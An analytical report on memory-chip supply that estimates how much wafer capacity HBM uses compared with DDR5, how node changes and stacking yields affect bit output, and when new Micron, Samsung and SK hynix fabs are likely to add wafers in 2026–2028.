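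An HBM wafer would deliver 960 GB, a third of the illustrative DDR5 wafer's output, if 52% of the memory printed on it reached a finished stack. The older densities gave a similar figure, 56%, and both figures assume a ratio of 3 and a hypothetical DDR5 wafer. That ratio is physically plausible if HBM makers lose nearly half the memory they print, but no maker publishes the yields needed to check this.

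### What stacking adds to the loss

When a stack fails, all its dies are lost, including the good ones. At 99% success per bond, going from twelve DRAM layers to sixteen lowers the share of good stacks from 88.6% (0.99^12) to 85.1% (0.99^16). The table includes other illustrative success rates.

| Success per bond | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 92.3% |
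| 99% | 92.3% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 98% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |

Testing catches most bad dies before stacking, but a few faults appear only afterwards, and these compound in the same way. If one die in 200 passes its test and then fails in the stack (again an illustrative figure), the share of good twelve-layer stacks falls from 88.6% to 83.5%.

Larger dies and lower die yields are more likely than taller stacks to explain most of an increase in the ratio from 3 to near 4. Going from twelve layers to sixteen at a 99% yield per bond raises the wafers needed per finished bit by only 4%, which would turn a ratio of 3 into 3.1. For stacking alone to raise the ratio to 4, the share of good stacks would have to fall from 89% to 66%, which at sixteen layers means a yield of about 97.5% per bond.

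The trade ratio excludes stacks lost when accelerator packages fail, because those losses happen after the memory maker ships the stacks. An estimate of finished accelerators still has to subtract them.

### From wafers to bits

Take a fixed number of wafers and call their output 1 if all of them make DDR5. Now give a share *h* to HBM at a trade ratio *r*. The remaining wafers produce 1 − *h*, and the HBM wafers produce *h*/*r*. Adding the two gives the total:

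**total bits = 1 − h(1 − 1/r)**

If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, moving 30% of wafers from DDR5 to HBM reduces total bit output to 80% of its original level, with 70% as DDR5 and 10% as HBM. If HBM takes four times as much, its share falls to 7.5% and the total to 77.5%. The AI industry then gets a quarter less HBM, although total output is only slightly lower.

HBM's share of bits is much lower than its share of wafers. In the 3-to-1 example it has 30% of the wafers but 10/80, or 12.5%, of the bits. Starting from a share of bits *b*, the share of wafers is:

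**h = br ÷ (1 − b + br)**

In *Five Fun HBM Facts*, independent memory analyst Webb puts HBM at 11% of DRAM bits and expects roughly 20% within four years. At 20%, HBM would take about 43% of wafers (0.6 ÷ 1.4) if each bit needs three times the wafer area of a DDR5 bit, and half if it needs four times. With 43% of wafers in HBM, total bit output would be 29% below the all-DDR5 level.

### A check from industry shares

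TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports HBM's shares of DRAM wafers and DRAM bits for the end of each year from 2025 to 2027. These shares imply how many times as many wafers HBM uses per bit as other DRAM. The multiple is the ratio of HBM wafers to other DRAM wafers, divided by the ratio of HBM bits to other DRAM bits.

| End of year | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Implied ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
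| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 2.3–2.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6–3.1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 2.7–3.1 |

The implied ratios are somewhat lower than Micron's, and lower than the three to four times that TrendForce gave in Seoul. One likely reason is that they compare HBM with the average of all ordinary DRAM, which includes older products and low-power DRAM. Low-power DRAM also has a trade ratio. In June 2026, Micron's management cited higher trade ratios in both HBM and low-power DRAM as a reason for rising costs per bit, according to Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026). If, for illustration, a bit of low-power DRAM took 1.2 times the wafers of a DDR5 bit, an HBM ratio of 3 to 1 against DDR5 would be 2.5 to 1 against low-power DRAM.

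The production lag, by contrast, makes the implied ratio look too high. A wafer takes months to become a finished HBM stack, and HBM production is growing, so the bits shipped at any time come from wafers started months earlier, when fewer were being started.

The ratio can look flat from 2026 to 2027 even if each HBM generation has a higher ratio than the last, because newer generations replace older ones gradually. TrendForce expects larger HBM dies in 2027, and Sean reports that it expects HBM4 to rise from 31% to 51% of HBM shipments that year. If HBM4 had a ratio of 4 and all other HBM a ratio of 3, the average would rise by 6%, from 3.3 to 3.5. That increase is too small to show in shares rounded to whole percentages.

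Even this slow rise in the ratio leaves the AI industry with less memory than it would otherwise have. With a fixed total number of wafers and no change in node, raising HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% increases HBM output by 36% if the ratio stays constant, but by only 29% if the average ratio rises from 3.3 to 3.5 at the same time.

The wafer shares look fairly solid, since Samsung gave almost the same forecast as TrendForce in September 2026. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) reports that Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the industry's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%. However, Samsung sells memory, and TrendForce had published its 30% forecast three months earlier, so the two forecasts may not be independent.

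### How many HBM wafers the makers can process

Makers and analysts usually quote HBM capacity as the number of wafers that can go through the via steps each month. Sean cites TrendForce's forecast that by the end of 2027 Samsung will go from 180,000 to 280,000 wafers a month and SK hynix from 200,000 to 260,000. Their combined capacity would rise 42% to 540,000.

The top die in each stack has no vias, so for twelve-layer stacks one wafer in twelve skips the via tools. The two companies' via capacity of 540,000 wafers a month could therefore support about 590,000 HBM wafers a month. If world DRAM output were still around 2.25 million wafers a month, as CSIS's estimate for 2025 implies, this would be 26% of the total before counting Micron. That makes a forecast of 30% for the whole industry plausible, though world output should also have grown by then.

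Through-silicon via capacity is an upper limit on HBM production. Korean industry estimates in 卜's article put Samsung's HBM wafer starts at about 250,000 a month in 2027, up from 180,000 in 2026. TrendForce's figure of 280,000 a month is Samsung's capacity at the end of 2027, so applying it to the whole year would count wafers that Samsung lacked the tools to process in January.

### Where estimates go wrong

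The largest errors come from confusing HBM's share of bits with its share of wafers. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, 30% of wafers yields only 12.5% of bits, so a reader who assumes 30% of bits overstates HBM supply by a factor of 2.4. At the same ratio, HBM with 20% of bits would use about 43% of wafers, so a reader who assumes 20% of wafers understates how much capacity HBM takes from other buyers.

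Each wafer moved to HBM removes exactly one wafer from ordinary DRAM, whatever the trade ratio. If HBM goes from 20% to 30% of wafers, ordinary DRAM falls from 80% of the total to 70%, a drop of 12.5%. 卜 suggests that the squeeze on ordinary DRAM may be two to three times the change in HBM's share, and Sean similarly writes that each wafer moved to HBM takes away more than one wafer's worth of other memory. Both mistakenly apply the ratio to the loss of ordinary DRAM, when it determines how much HBM the industry gets in exchange. The ratio magnifies the loss only when the calculation starts from a required amount of HBM. For example, making an extra million gigabytes of HBM means giving up three million gigabytes of DDR5.

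Cost ratios are easy to mistake for wafer ratios because the numbers are similar. Webb puts HBM3's cost per bit at about four times that of DDR5, or 3.5 times in his own model. These figures include bonding, testing and other steps that use no extra DRAM wafers. Using a trade ratio of 4 when the true value is 3 would underestimate how much HBM a given number of wafers can produce by a quarter.

Prices are an even worse guide to wafer use. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that HBM sold for about five times the price of DDR5 per bit. But TrendForce calculated that a wafer of HBM had earned less than a wafer of DDR5 for server modules since the first quarter of 2026. Both can be true of the same products at the same time only if the trade ratio is above 5. The two comparisons probably use different contracts or dates, and neither price ratio measures how much silicon HBM needs.

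One maker's numbers can't represent the industry, because companies put very different shares of their DRAM wafers into HBM. Naji and Bilbao estimated in January 2026 that SK hynix's share was more than half, when TrendForce's figure for the industry was 18%. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, a share of one-half cuts total bit output by a third, and a share of 18% cuts it by 12%. That ratio probably varies between companies too, since Samsung builds HBM4 on a newer node than its rivals, and Patel and colleagues judged in 2025 that Samsung's HBM yields were the worst of the three makers.

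Suppliers also differ in how they make base dies. Micron said in December 2025 that it makes the base dies for HBM4 in-house. If each is about as large as the dies above it, it adds about 8% to the silicon used for a stack of twelve. Samsung makes its base dies on its logic process, so they don't use capacity on its DRAM lines. It is unknown whether Micron includes base dies in its trade ratio.

For an industry estimate, a ratio of 3 is reasonable for HBM3E, and a range of 3 to 4 is reasonable for HBM4 and HBM4E. The range allows for Micron's warning without assuming it is correct. A ratio of 2.5 to 3 suits calculations that compare HBM with all ordinary DRAM instead of current DDR5.

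### What could lower the ratio

Better yields would reduce the ratio most. If the share of an HBM wafer's memory that ends up in finished stacks rose from 56% to 65% (illustrative figures), a ratio of 3 would fall to 2.6. Yields improve as engineers gain experience with a product, and Bhatia said in May that Micron's HBM4 yields were ahead of expectations. But the products keep changing. Micron plans to increase production of HBM4E in 2027, on a different node, and will have to solve new yield problems.

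Shorter stacks would also reduce losses. Sean reports that chip designers are moving to eight-layer HBM4, which TrendForce expects to overtake the twelve-layer version in the second half of 2027. If 99% of bonds succeed, eight-layer stacks yield 4% more finished memory from the same number of DRAM dies. Micron might see almost none of that gain in HBM4 because it makes its own base dies, and using one for every eight DRAM dies instead of every twelve would take nearly 4% more silicon. TSMC will make Micron's HBM4E base dies, which removes this problem and should free some of Micron's own wafers.

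Hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly without bumps, is less promising for this purpose. It mainly makes the stack thinner, and makers would use the saved height to add layers. Patel and colleagues say acceptable yields are extremely difficult to achieve even with two layers. Makers have repeatedly postponed the method, and Tom's Hardware reported from Hot Chips that SK hynix has now pushed it back to HBM5.

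Designers could also accept slower memory with fewer banks. Sreeramaneni said that closing the gap with DDR5 would mean giving up performance, and that Micron won't do this. Accelerator designers also have little reason to ask for slower memory as long as their chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Micron expects the ratio to rise, and the known ways of lowering it look too small or too late to change that by the end of 2027. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer bits from each HBM wafer, because newer nodes improve both HBM and DDR5. If a new node raised the illustrative DDR5 wafer from 2,880 GB to 3,600 GB while the ratio rose from 3 to 3.75, an HBM wafer would still deliver 960 GB, because the higher ratio would offset the entire gain from the node.

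## How much each new DRAM generation adds to output

Each new node still raises the number of bits a wafer yields for a given product, but the gain is getting smaller. In June 2026, Micron described node changes as "driving slower bit growth over time".

A company's average bits per wafer can fall even when a new node increases the output of both its DDR5 and HBM wafers. In an illustrative case, a new node adds 10% to the output of every wafer, and the maker raises HBM's share of its wafers from 25% to 40% in the same year. At a trade ratio of 3, the shift to HBM alone would lower average output per wafer by 12%. With the gain from the new node, the average falls by 3%.

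Micron expects its average cost per bit of DRAM to rise, according to Moo Live's transcript of the *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. The company attributes the increase to products that cost more to make and to the start-up of new fabs, not to nodes with lower bit density.

### The gains makers have announced

Memory makers often state the output gain when they launch a node. The table lists gains from launch announcements since 2021, each relative to the same maker's previous node.

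| Node | Maker | Announced | Stated gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-alpha (1a) | Micron | January 2021 | 40% higher density |
| 1-alpha (1a) | SK hynix | July 2021 | 25% more chips per wafer |
| 1-alpha (1a) | Samsung | October 2021 | about 20% higher wafer productivity |
| 1-beta (1b) | Micron | November 2022 | over 35% higher density |
| 1-beta (1b) | Samsung | May 2023 | up to 20% higher wafer productivity |
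| 1-gamma (1c) | SK hynix | August 2024 | over 30% higher productivity |
| 1-gamma (1c) | Micron | February 2025 | over 30% more bits per wafer |

Only Micron's figures show a steady decline. Samsung's gain stayed at about 20%, and SK hynix's rose. The makers also use different measures and can choose which product to compare, so these seven numbers alone are weak evidence of a slowdown.

Micron's slowdown is clearer in annual terms because the time between its nodes has also grown. The 35% gain over the 21 months between the 1-alpha and 1-beta announcements works out to about 19% a year, and the 30% gain over the next 28 months to about 12%. These rates are rough because some announcements mark volume shipments and others mark samples.

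The slowdown is much larger over the long run. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that DRAM density doubled every 18 months when growth was fastest, or rose about a hundredfold in a decade. In the ten years before the article, density only doubled, which is about 7% a year, while logic chips were still gaining 30–40% every two years. The most common DRAM chip was still 16 gigabits, a size that had been in volume production for eight years.

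This record is hard to reconcile with the launch announcements. Micron's stated gains for 1-alpha and 1-beta multiply to 1.9, so those two nodes alone would account for nearly all of the decade's doubling. Either the earlier nodes in that decade added almost nothing or launch figures overstate what a typical product gains, and probably both are partly true. A launch figure is therefore best treated as the most that a wafer gains by changing node.

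HBM may gain less than the announced figure because its vias don't necessarily shrink with its memory cells. To use illustrative numbers again, if a node gives DDR5 30% more bits per wafer, and vias of unchanged size cover 15% of an HBM die, the HBM wafer gains only 24%. A trade ratio of 3 would then rise to 3.1 even if yields didn't change.

### Why DRAM cells are hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite each cell as often as every 32 milliseconds. Patel and colleagues put the charge in a freshly written cell at only about 40,000 electrons.

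A smaller cell leaves less room for the capacitor, which still has to hold enough charge to be read. Makers have responded by making capacitors taller. Modern ones are about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, and their height is approaching 100 times their width.

The charge a capacitor can hold depends on the surface area of its walls, which is proportional to its width times its height. If a maker shrinks the cell by 10% in each direction, 23% more cells fit in the same area, but each capacitor is 10% narrower and has to be 11% taller to hold the same charge. Its ratio of height to width rises by 23%, from 100 to 123. With the same materials and shape, this ratio rises in proportion to density, which makes the capacitor's hole harder to etch.

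Etching that hole straight is already very difficult. A deeper etch needs a thicker protective mask, which needs a thicker layer of light-sensitive resist, and thicker resist is harder to pattern finely. The maker must then coat the hole's walls with several defect-free layers, each a few nanometres thick.

The charge is also hard to read because, when the transistor turns on, it spreads along the bitline, which has about five times the cell's capacitance. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline amplifies the difference between that line's voltage and the voltage of an idle neighbouring bitline.

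For a cell charged to 1 volt and a bitline starting at 0.5 volts (illustrative values), the signal is:

**signal = 0.5 volts × cell capacitance ÷ (cell capacitance + bitline capacitance)**

Patel and colleagues give a cell capacitance of 6–7 femtofarads and a bitline capacitance of just over 30. With values of 6.5 and 30, the signal is 89 millivolts. If the cell's capacitance fell to 5 femtofarads, the signal would fall by a fifth, to 71 millivolts. The amplifiers have to shrink along with the bitlines, and smaller amplifiers vary more from one to the next, so they become less sensitive as the signal weakens. A maker could strengthen the signal by shortening the bitlines, but the chip would then need more amplifiers, which take up area that stores no data.

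### What EUV lithography changes

Lithography uses light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. Older tools use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which can't print the finest DRAM features in one exposure, so makers pattern these layers with several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching (multiple patterning). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print many of these layers with a single exposure each.

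EUV lithography reduces the number of process steps but hasn't restored the old rate of density gains. Patel and colleagues observe that density improved little when Samsung introduced EUV in its 1z generation and SK hynix did so in 1a. This makes sense if the capacitor and the sense amplifier are the main obstacles, because printing finer features doesn't increase the charge a cell stores.

DRAM makers are adopting more extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Micron needed an EUV tool in its Japanese fab before it could make 1-gamma there, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), and it plans to use more EUV starting with its next node, 1-delta. The supply of EUV tools therefore affects how quickly the industry can change nodes as well as equip new fabs.

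### Why a new node can need more floor space

Each processing step occupies a tool for some time. If a new node needs more steps per wafer, the fab needs more tools to process the same number of wafers each month, and those tools need cleanroom space. A fab with spare space can add them. In a full cleanroom, the maker has to accept fewer wafers:

**gain from a full cleanroom = (1 + gain in bits per wafer) ÷ (1 + increase in floor space per wafer) − 1**

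Suppose a new node gives 30% more bits per wafer but needs 10% more floor space per wafer. A full cleanroom that processed 100,000 wafers a month can now process about 91,000, and its bit output rises by about 18%. If the node gives only 15% more bits per wafer, output rises by about 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why floor space matters more as node gains shrink.

Micron's building plans suggest that the effect is real, though they don't show how large it is. In December 2025 Micron said it was adding cleanroom space in Hiroshima to support its advanced DRAM nodes. In March 2026 it gave the space taken up by node changes as one reason for a new cleanroom in Singapore, but that cleanroom is for NAND, the flash memory used for storage, which goes through different steps. Samsung and SK hynix have also said that increasingly complex processes limit how quickly new capacity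 can come online (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

All three companies have an interest in stressing scarcity, and EUV can reduce the loss of wafer output at a node change because one exposure can replace several older steps. An estimate shouldn't assume a particular loss at every node change, but nor should it apply the full gain per wafer to a fab with no spare room.

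### Output lost during a conversion

Switching to a new node interrupts production. The manufacturer has to stop part of a line, replace or adjust tools, and run test wafers until the yield is high enough to sell the product. Even then, a wafer on the new node may produce no more working bits than an old one did until the yield improves further.

Converting a production line to a new DRAM generation can slightly reduce output in the year of the change and raise it only in the following year. For example, a hypothetical line produces 100 units of memory a month and starts converting on 1 July. It produces nothing in July, 100 units a month in August and September while yields are low, and 130 a month from October. Its total for the year is 1,190 units, compared with 1,200 without the conversion. The next year's total is 1,560, a rise of 31%.

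The interruption to output is shorter when yields improve faster. Micron said in September 2025 that 1-gamma had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous node. This suggests that a new generation doesn't always take longer to become productive than the last, even though the processes are more complex.

A shortage gives makers a reason to delay converting to newer nodes, because they lose sales at high prices for every month that production is idle. Customers who still need older products can also delay conversions. In the same remarks, Micron expected continued demand for DDR4 and its low-power version to slow the industry's move to newer nodes in 2026. Based on Micron's launch figures, converting from 1-alpha to 1-gamma would increase output per wafer by about 75%.

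### Calculating a year's bit growth

Total DRAM output depends on the number of wafers, the bits each wafer yields for a given product, and the division of wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. An estimator can multiply the three effects:

**bit growth = (1 + wafer growth) × (1 + node gain) × HBM effect − 1**

The HBM effect is total output per wafer after the shift to HBM divided by total output per wafer before it, on the same node.

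Suppose, for illustration, that the industry processes 8% more wafers, the average node gain is 15%, and HBM's share of wafers rises from 25% to 32% at a trade ratio of 3. The shift to HBM lowers output per wafer from 83.3% to 78.7% of what an industry making only DDR5 would produce, a factor of 0.944. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.15 and 0.944 gives 1.172, so total output grows by about 17%.

The node gain in this formula is an average over all wafers in a year. If a new node adds 30% to output per wafer and makers move half their wafers to it in one year, the average gain is 15%. If they move a quarter, it is 7.5%. Using the full 30% seriously overstates the gain unless every wafer changes node at once.

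The table shows how the result changes with the node gain and the HBM share. The last two rows use TrendForce's year-end HBM shares, but the wafer growth and node gains are still illustrative.

| Case | HBM share of wafers | Wafer growth | Node gain | Bit growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 25% to 32% | 8% | 15% | 17% |
| Micron's recent pace between nodes | 25% to 32% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
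| Long-run density growth | 25% to 32% | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| TrendForce's shares for 2026 | 18% to 22% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| TrendForce's shares for 2027 | 22% to 30% | 8% | 15% | 16% |

Total growth depends far more on the node gain than on the trade ratio. In the main example, raising the ratio from 3 to 4 lowers total growth by about one percentage point, while lowering the node gain from 15% to 7% cuts total growth in half.

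Growth in total DRAM output is a poor guide to how much memory AI chips will get. In the main example, HBM output rises 59% and ordinary DRAM output only 13%, because HBM takes a larger share of a larger number of wafers. These figures assume that the new node increases output per wafer as much for HBM as for ordinary DRAM.

HBM wafers may not get the gain from a new node. Micron planned to move other products to 1-gamma in 2026 and use the freed 1-beta capacity for HBM. If HBM wafers get no node gain in the example, HBM output rises 38% instead of 59%, while total growth only drops from 17% to 15%. An estimator working from total bit growth could miss most of the difference in HBM output, so estimating accelerator supply requires knowing which node the HBM makers use.

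### Industry growth in 2026

Micron's forecasts are the most convenient check on the calculation. They cover the whole industry, and the company has revised them during the year.

| Date of forecast | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | high teens (demand) | no figure |
| December 2025 | low 20s (demand) | around 20% (shipments) |
| June 2026 | no figure | low to mid 20s (shipments) |

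With TrendForce's HBM shares for 2026, the formula gives 20% growth, the same as Micron's December forecast. Modest wafer growth and partial conversion to a new node are therefore enough to explain the forecast. The match doesn't confirm the figures of 8% for wafer growth and 15% for the node gain, since 10% and 13% would give almost the same result.

Micron's forecast is also consistent with new nodes adding a lot of output. The company expected its DRAM shipments to grow by about 20% in 2026 and most of its supply growth to come from the move to 1-gamma. On those figures, the move would contribute more than ten percentage points of growth.

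The June forecast of 23% is harder to explain. The formula gives that figure with about 10% more wafers instead of 8%, or with a node gain of about 17% instead of 15%. Some of the increase may have come from sales of existing stock, which count toward the shipments Micron forecasts but not the production the formula estimates. Selling ten days' worth of stock would add almost 3% to a year's shipments, but makers can't sell the same stock again in 2027.

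Forecasts of bit growth can be off by a few percentage points even when the year is nearly over. Between September and December 2025, Micron raised its estimate of that year's demand growth by several percentage points. That was too little time for a new node or fab to have caused the change.

Growth was somewhat slower in the most recent quarter. Counterpoint reports that bit shipments rose about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 17% over a year if that pace continued. One quarter can easily be unusual, but the annual rate is closer to the main example than to Micron's June forecast.

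### Growth in 2027

The shift to HBM should hold back total bit growth more in 2027 than in 2026. Based on TrendForce's year-end HBM shares, it lowers output per wafer by 3% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. If wafer growth and the node gain are the same in both years, total bit growth falls from 20% to 16%.

The node gain could also be smaller, at least at Micron. The company expected 1-gamma to supply most of its bits from the second half of 2026, and its next node enters volume production only in the second half of 2027. As an illustration, if 1-gamma's share of Micron's wafers averages 40% in 2026 and 65% in 2027, and a 1-gamma wafer holds 30% more bits than Micron's other wafers, the node gain in 2027 would be only 7%. SK hynix, which built its first HBM4 on 1b, may have more of its conversion to 1c still ahead.

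More wafers could make up for this. If the industry's average node gain is 10% in 2027, wafer growth of 8% gives total growth of 11%, and wafer growth of 15% gives 19%. Micron told analysts in March 2026 that it could bring some more supply online in 2027, after a modest amount in 2026, but that this would barely narrow the gap with demand. A reasonable central estimate for 2027 is growth in the middle to high teens. Most of the uncertainty is in how many wafers new cleanrooms can add.

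Market forecasts for 2027 differ. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects growing DRAM capacity and changes in demand to narrow the supply gap significantly (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). TrendForce expects DRAM to stay in short supply all year, but expects price rises to slow each quarter and possibly stop in the second half (金融界, 2026, *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓*).

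TrendForce also forecasts that DRAM revenue will rise 69% to $1.15 trillion, but revenue alone can't show how many bits the industry will produce. Revenue would reach that level if output grew 16% and the average price per bit rose 46%, or if output grew 25% and the price rose 35%.

In September 2025, Micron expected demand for DRAM bits to grow at a mid-teens percentage rate over the medium term, so supply growth of about 16% would have looked sufficient. That is now too little because demand has grown much faster than Micron expected.

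### Vertical transistors and 3D DRAM

Makers are developing new cell designs because the present one is becoming very difficult to shrink. Engineers describe a cell's area in terms of F, half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. DRAM has used cells with an area of 6F² since 2007. A 4F² cell would take up a third less area without needing finer lines.

The smaller cell needs a vertical-channel transistor. In today's cells, current flows sideways through the transistor. Turning the channel upright puts the bitline below the transistor and the capacitor above it, so the cell fits into a narrower column.

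Making each cell a third smaller would fit 50% more cells in the same space, but cells cover only part of a die. If they cover 70% of it, for example, the die shrinks by 23% and 30% more dies fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues also put the theoretical gain at 30% and expect the actual gain to be smaller. HBM would benefit less than DDR5 because vias and additional bank circuits take up more of its area.

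The new transistor also makes production harder. Samsung's process builds the transistors and bitlines on one wafer, flips it over and bonds it to a supporting wafer. It then thins the upper side until the other ends of the transistors are exposed, and builds the capacitors on top. Bonding and thinning need tools and floor space, so in a full cleanroom they would offset some of the gain.

CXMT showed that the design can work when it presented an 18-nanometre DRAM with 4F² cells and vertical transistors in late 2023, but the demonstration gives little indication of yields in mass production. Patel and colleagues suspect that CXMT turned to the design early because it had trouble shrinking ordinary cells, while the three larger makers could still shrink theirs.

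3D DRAM would stack many layers of cells within a single die, whereas HBM stacks finished dies. A common approach is to lay the tall capacitor on its side, which makes each cell much longer. If a sideways cell took up 30 times the area of a current one (an illustrative figure), the die would need 30 layers to match today's density and 45 to exceed it by half. Makers would have to etch and fill all those layers with very few defects.

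Neither vertical transistors nor 3D DRAM is likely to add noticeable volume by the end of 2027. Micron announced its 1-gamma generation in early 2025 and expected it to supply most of the company's bits only in the second half of 2026. On the same timetable, a design that entered production at the start of 2027 would not supply most of its maker's bits until the second half of 2028. Vertical transistors are closer to production, while 3D DRAM requires a much larger change in manufacturing.

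The new cell could reach HBM later still, as 1-gamma did at Micron and SK hynix. Makers have good reason to prove an unfamiliar cell in ordinary DRAM before stacking twelve dies that depend on it.

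## How to date the output of a new memory factory

A new memory fab takes roughly two and a half years to get from groundwork to its first wafers, and more than a year after that to fill with tools. Micron, for example, had begun preparing the ground for its second Idaho fab by March 2026 and expects the first wafers in late 2028. On that timetable, only a fab already under construction by mid-2025 can produce wafers in 2027. It is still uncertain how quickly the existing projects will open and how much of their output will reach customers by the end of 2027.

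### From empty site to full production

Building a memory factory begins with securing a site, permits, and agreements for power and water. Builders then level the ground, pour the foundations, and put up the shell. Inside, they fit out the cleanroom with air filters, vibration-resistant floors, and pipes for gases and ultrapure water. Crews can bring in, connect, and test the processing tools only after this work is done.

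Engineers use the first wafers mostly to adjust the tools until enough of the dies work. Customers also test chips from a new line before they accept them, a step called qualification. After approval, output grows as the maker installs more tools.

Large fabs open in stages. SK hynix's first fab at Yongin, Y1, has six cleanroom phases in one building, according to a March 2026 *Korea JoongAng Daily* article reposted by SemiWiki (2026). Together, the phases have room for 300,000 wafers a month, or about 50,000 each. The company can start production in the early phases while the later ones are under construction.

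Current projects give a rough length for each stage. Only the New York intervals are history, since the others end with a planned date.

| Interval | Project | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement to ground-breaking | Micron, New York | over 3 years |
| Ground-breaking to first concrete | Micron, New York | 6 months |
| Ground-breaking to tool installation | Micron, Hiroshima | 24–30 months |
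| Ground preparation to first wafers | Micron, second Idaho fab | about 2½ years |
| Finished building to tool installation | SK hynix, Yongin | 2–4 months |
| Tool installation to first operation | SK hynix, Yongin | 9 months at most |
| Finished building to mass production | Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | 1–2 years |
| Purchase of an existing fab to sizeable shipments | Micron, Tongluo | about 15 months |

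Construction is the longest step after permitting. Micron's Tongluo site in Taiwan has the shortest overall schedule because the building already existed when Micron bought the site from the chipmaker Powerchip in March 2026.

SK hynix and Samsung both plan to finish their new fab buildings in Korea in the first half of 2027. SK hynix expects to operate the first phases of its fab, Y1, that same year, while Samsung plans mass production at its fab, P5, for late 2028. Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since a fab can "begin operation" with a handful of wafers.

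### What an announced date means

Micron usually dates a fab by its first wafer output. In December 2025 it said its second Idaho fab would be "operational" by the end of 2028, and by June 2026 it expected the first wafers in late 2028. "Operational" therefore meant the start of production, well before full volume.

Sales from a new fab start after it produces its first wafers. Micron expects wafers from its first Idaho fab, ID1, in mid-2027. But according to MarketBeat, its operations chief, Manish Bhatia, expected the fab to affect "revenue shipments" only around fiscal 2028, which could mean any time from about September 2027 to August 2028. Bhatia also said that other large projects in the industry have broadly similar timelines.

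Press reports often mix up the stages. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, says Micron's New York fab broke ground in July 2026, ahead of schedule. Micron had already broken ground there in January. In July it poured the first concrete, as 박 (2026) reports in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*. 박 expects DRAM production there from 2029, but in late 2025 Micron delayed the start from about 2028 to 2030, and it has kept to 2030 since. The company's date is safer, and *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) repeated it in December.

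Sources also conflict on Micron's Hiroshima expansion. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), a report on Micron's latest results, gives the second half of 2028 for first output. But Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) both give that half-year for moving in equipment, and the EconoTimes article adds that production will grow in phases afterwards. Equipment has to arrive before the factory can produce wafers, so sizeable output is more likely in 2029.

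Judging from these cases, mass production starts roughly a year and a half after the building is completed. First wafers come roughly six to nine months after the tools arrive, and sales begin several months after that. The ramp to full volume then takes another year or more.

### The projects that matter

The next table covers the main DRAM projects of the three HBM makers, plus a flash-memory fab in Singapore that is easy to mistake for a DRAM project. The Korean entries are as of March 2026. Micron's remarks include floor areas for some sites but no wafer counts.

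| Project | Planned wafers per month | Latest reported stage in 2026 | Planned dates | Changes of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | — | construction well under way | first wafers mid-2027 | second half of 2027 until December 2025 |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | — | construction well under way | first wafers late 2028 | "beyond 2028" for added capacity in September 2025 |
| Micron, New York | — | first concrete in July | first wafers 2030 | about 2028 until late 2025 |
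| Micron, Hiroshima | — (300,000 square feet) | ground-breaking by July | tools in second half of 2028 | none |
| Micron, Singapore | flash memory only | under construction | first wafers in second half of 2028 | none |
| Micron, Tongluo | — (300,000 square feet) | purchase complete in March | sizeable shipments mid-2027 | about a quarter later until June 2026 |
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | up to 80,000 by end of 2026 | producing and expanding | growth through 2026 | none |
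| SK hynix Y1, Yongin | 150,000, later 300,000 | under construction | building complete February 2027, first phases in use that year | completion earlier than first planned |
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek | over 200,000 on the 1c node by end of 2026 | converting lines and adding tools | growth through 2026 | none |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | about 150,000 | under construction | building complete in first half of 2027, mass production late 2028 | halted in the last downturn, now about six months ahead of the earlier plan |

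SemiWiki reports that M15X had a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month in 2025 and would add up to 70,000, which gives the 80,000 figure. P4's 200,000 includes lines that already made DRAM on older nodes. The P5 figure comes from the brokerage SK Securities, which expected Samsung and SK hynix each to have cleanroom space for another 150,000 wafers a month once their new buildings were ready, but expected large-scale spending on tools to begin only later in 2027. Much of that space will therefore be empty at first.

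Among later projects, Micron has begun a second cleanroom at Tongluo, about as large as the existing one. Samsung's P6 and SK hynix's second fab at Yongin should both start construction around the third quarter of 2028. If they take as long as ID2, they won't produce wafers before about 2031.

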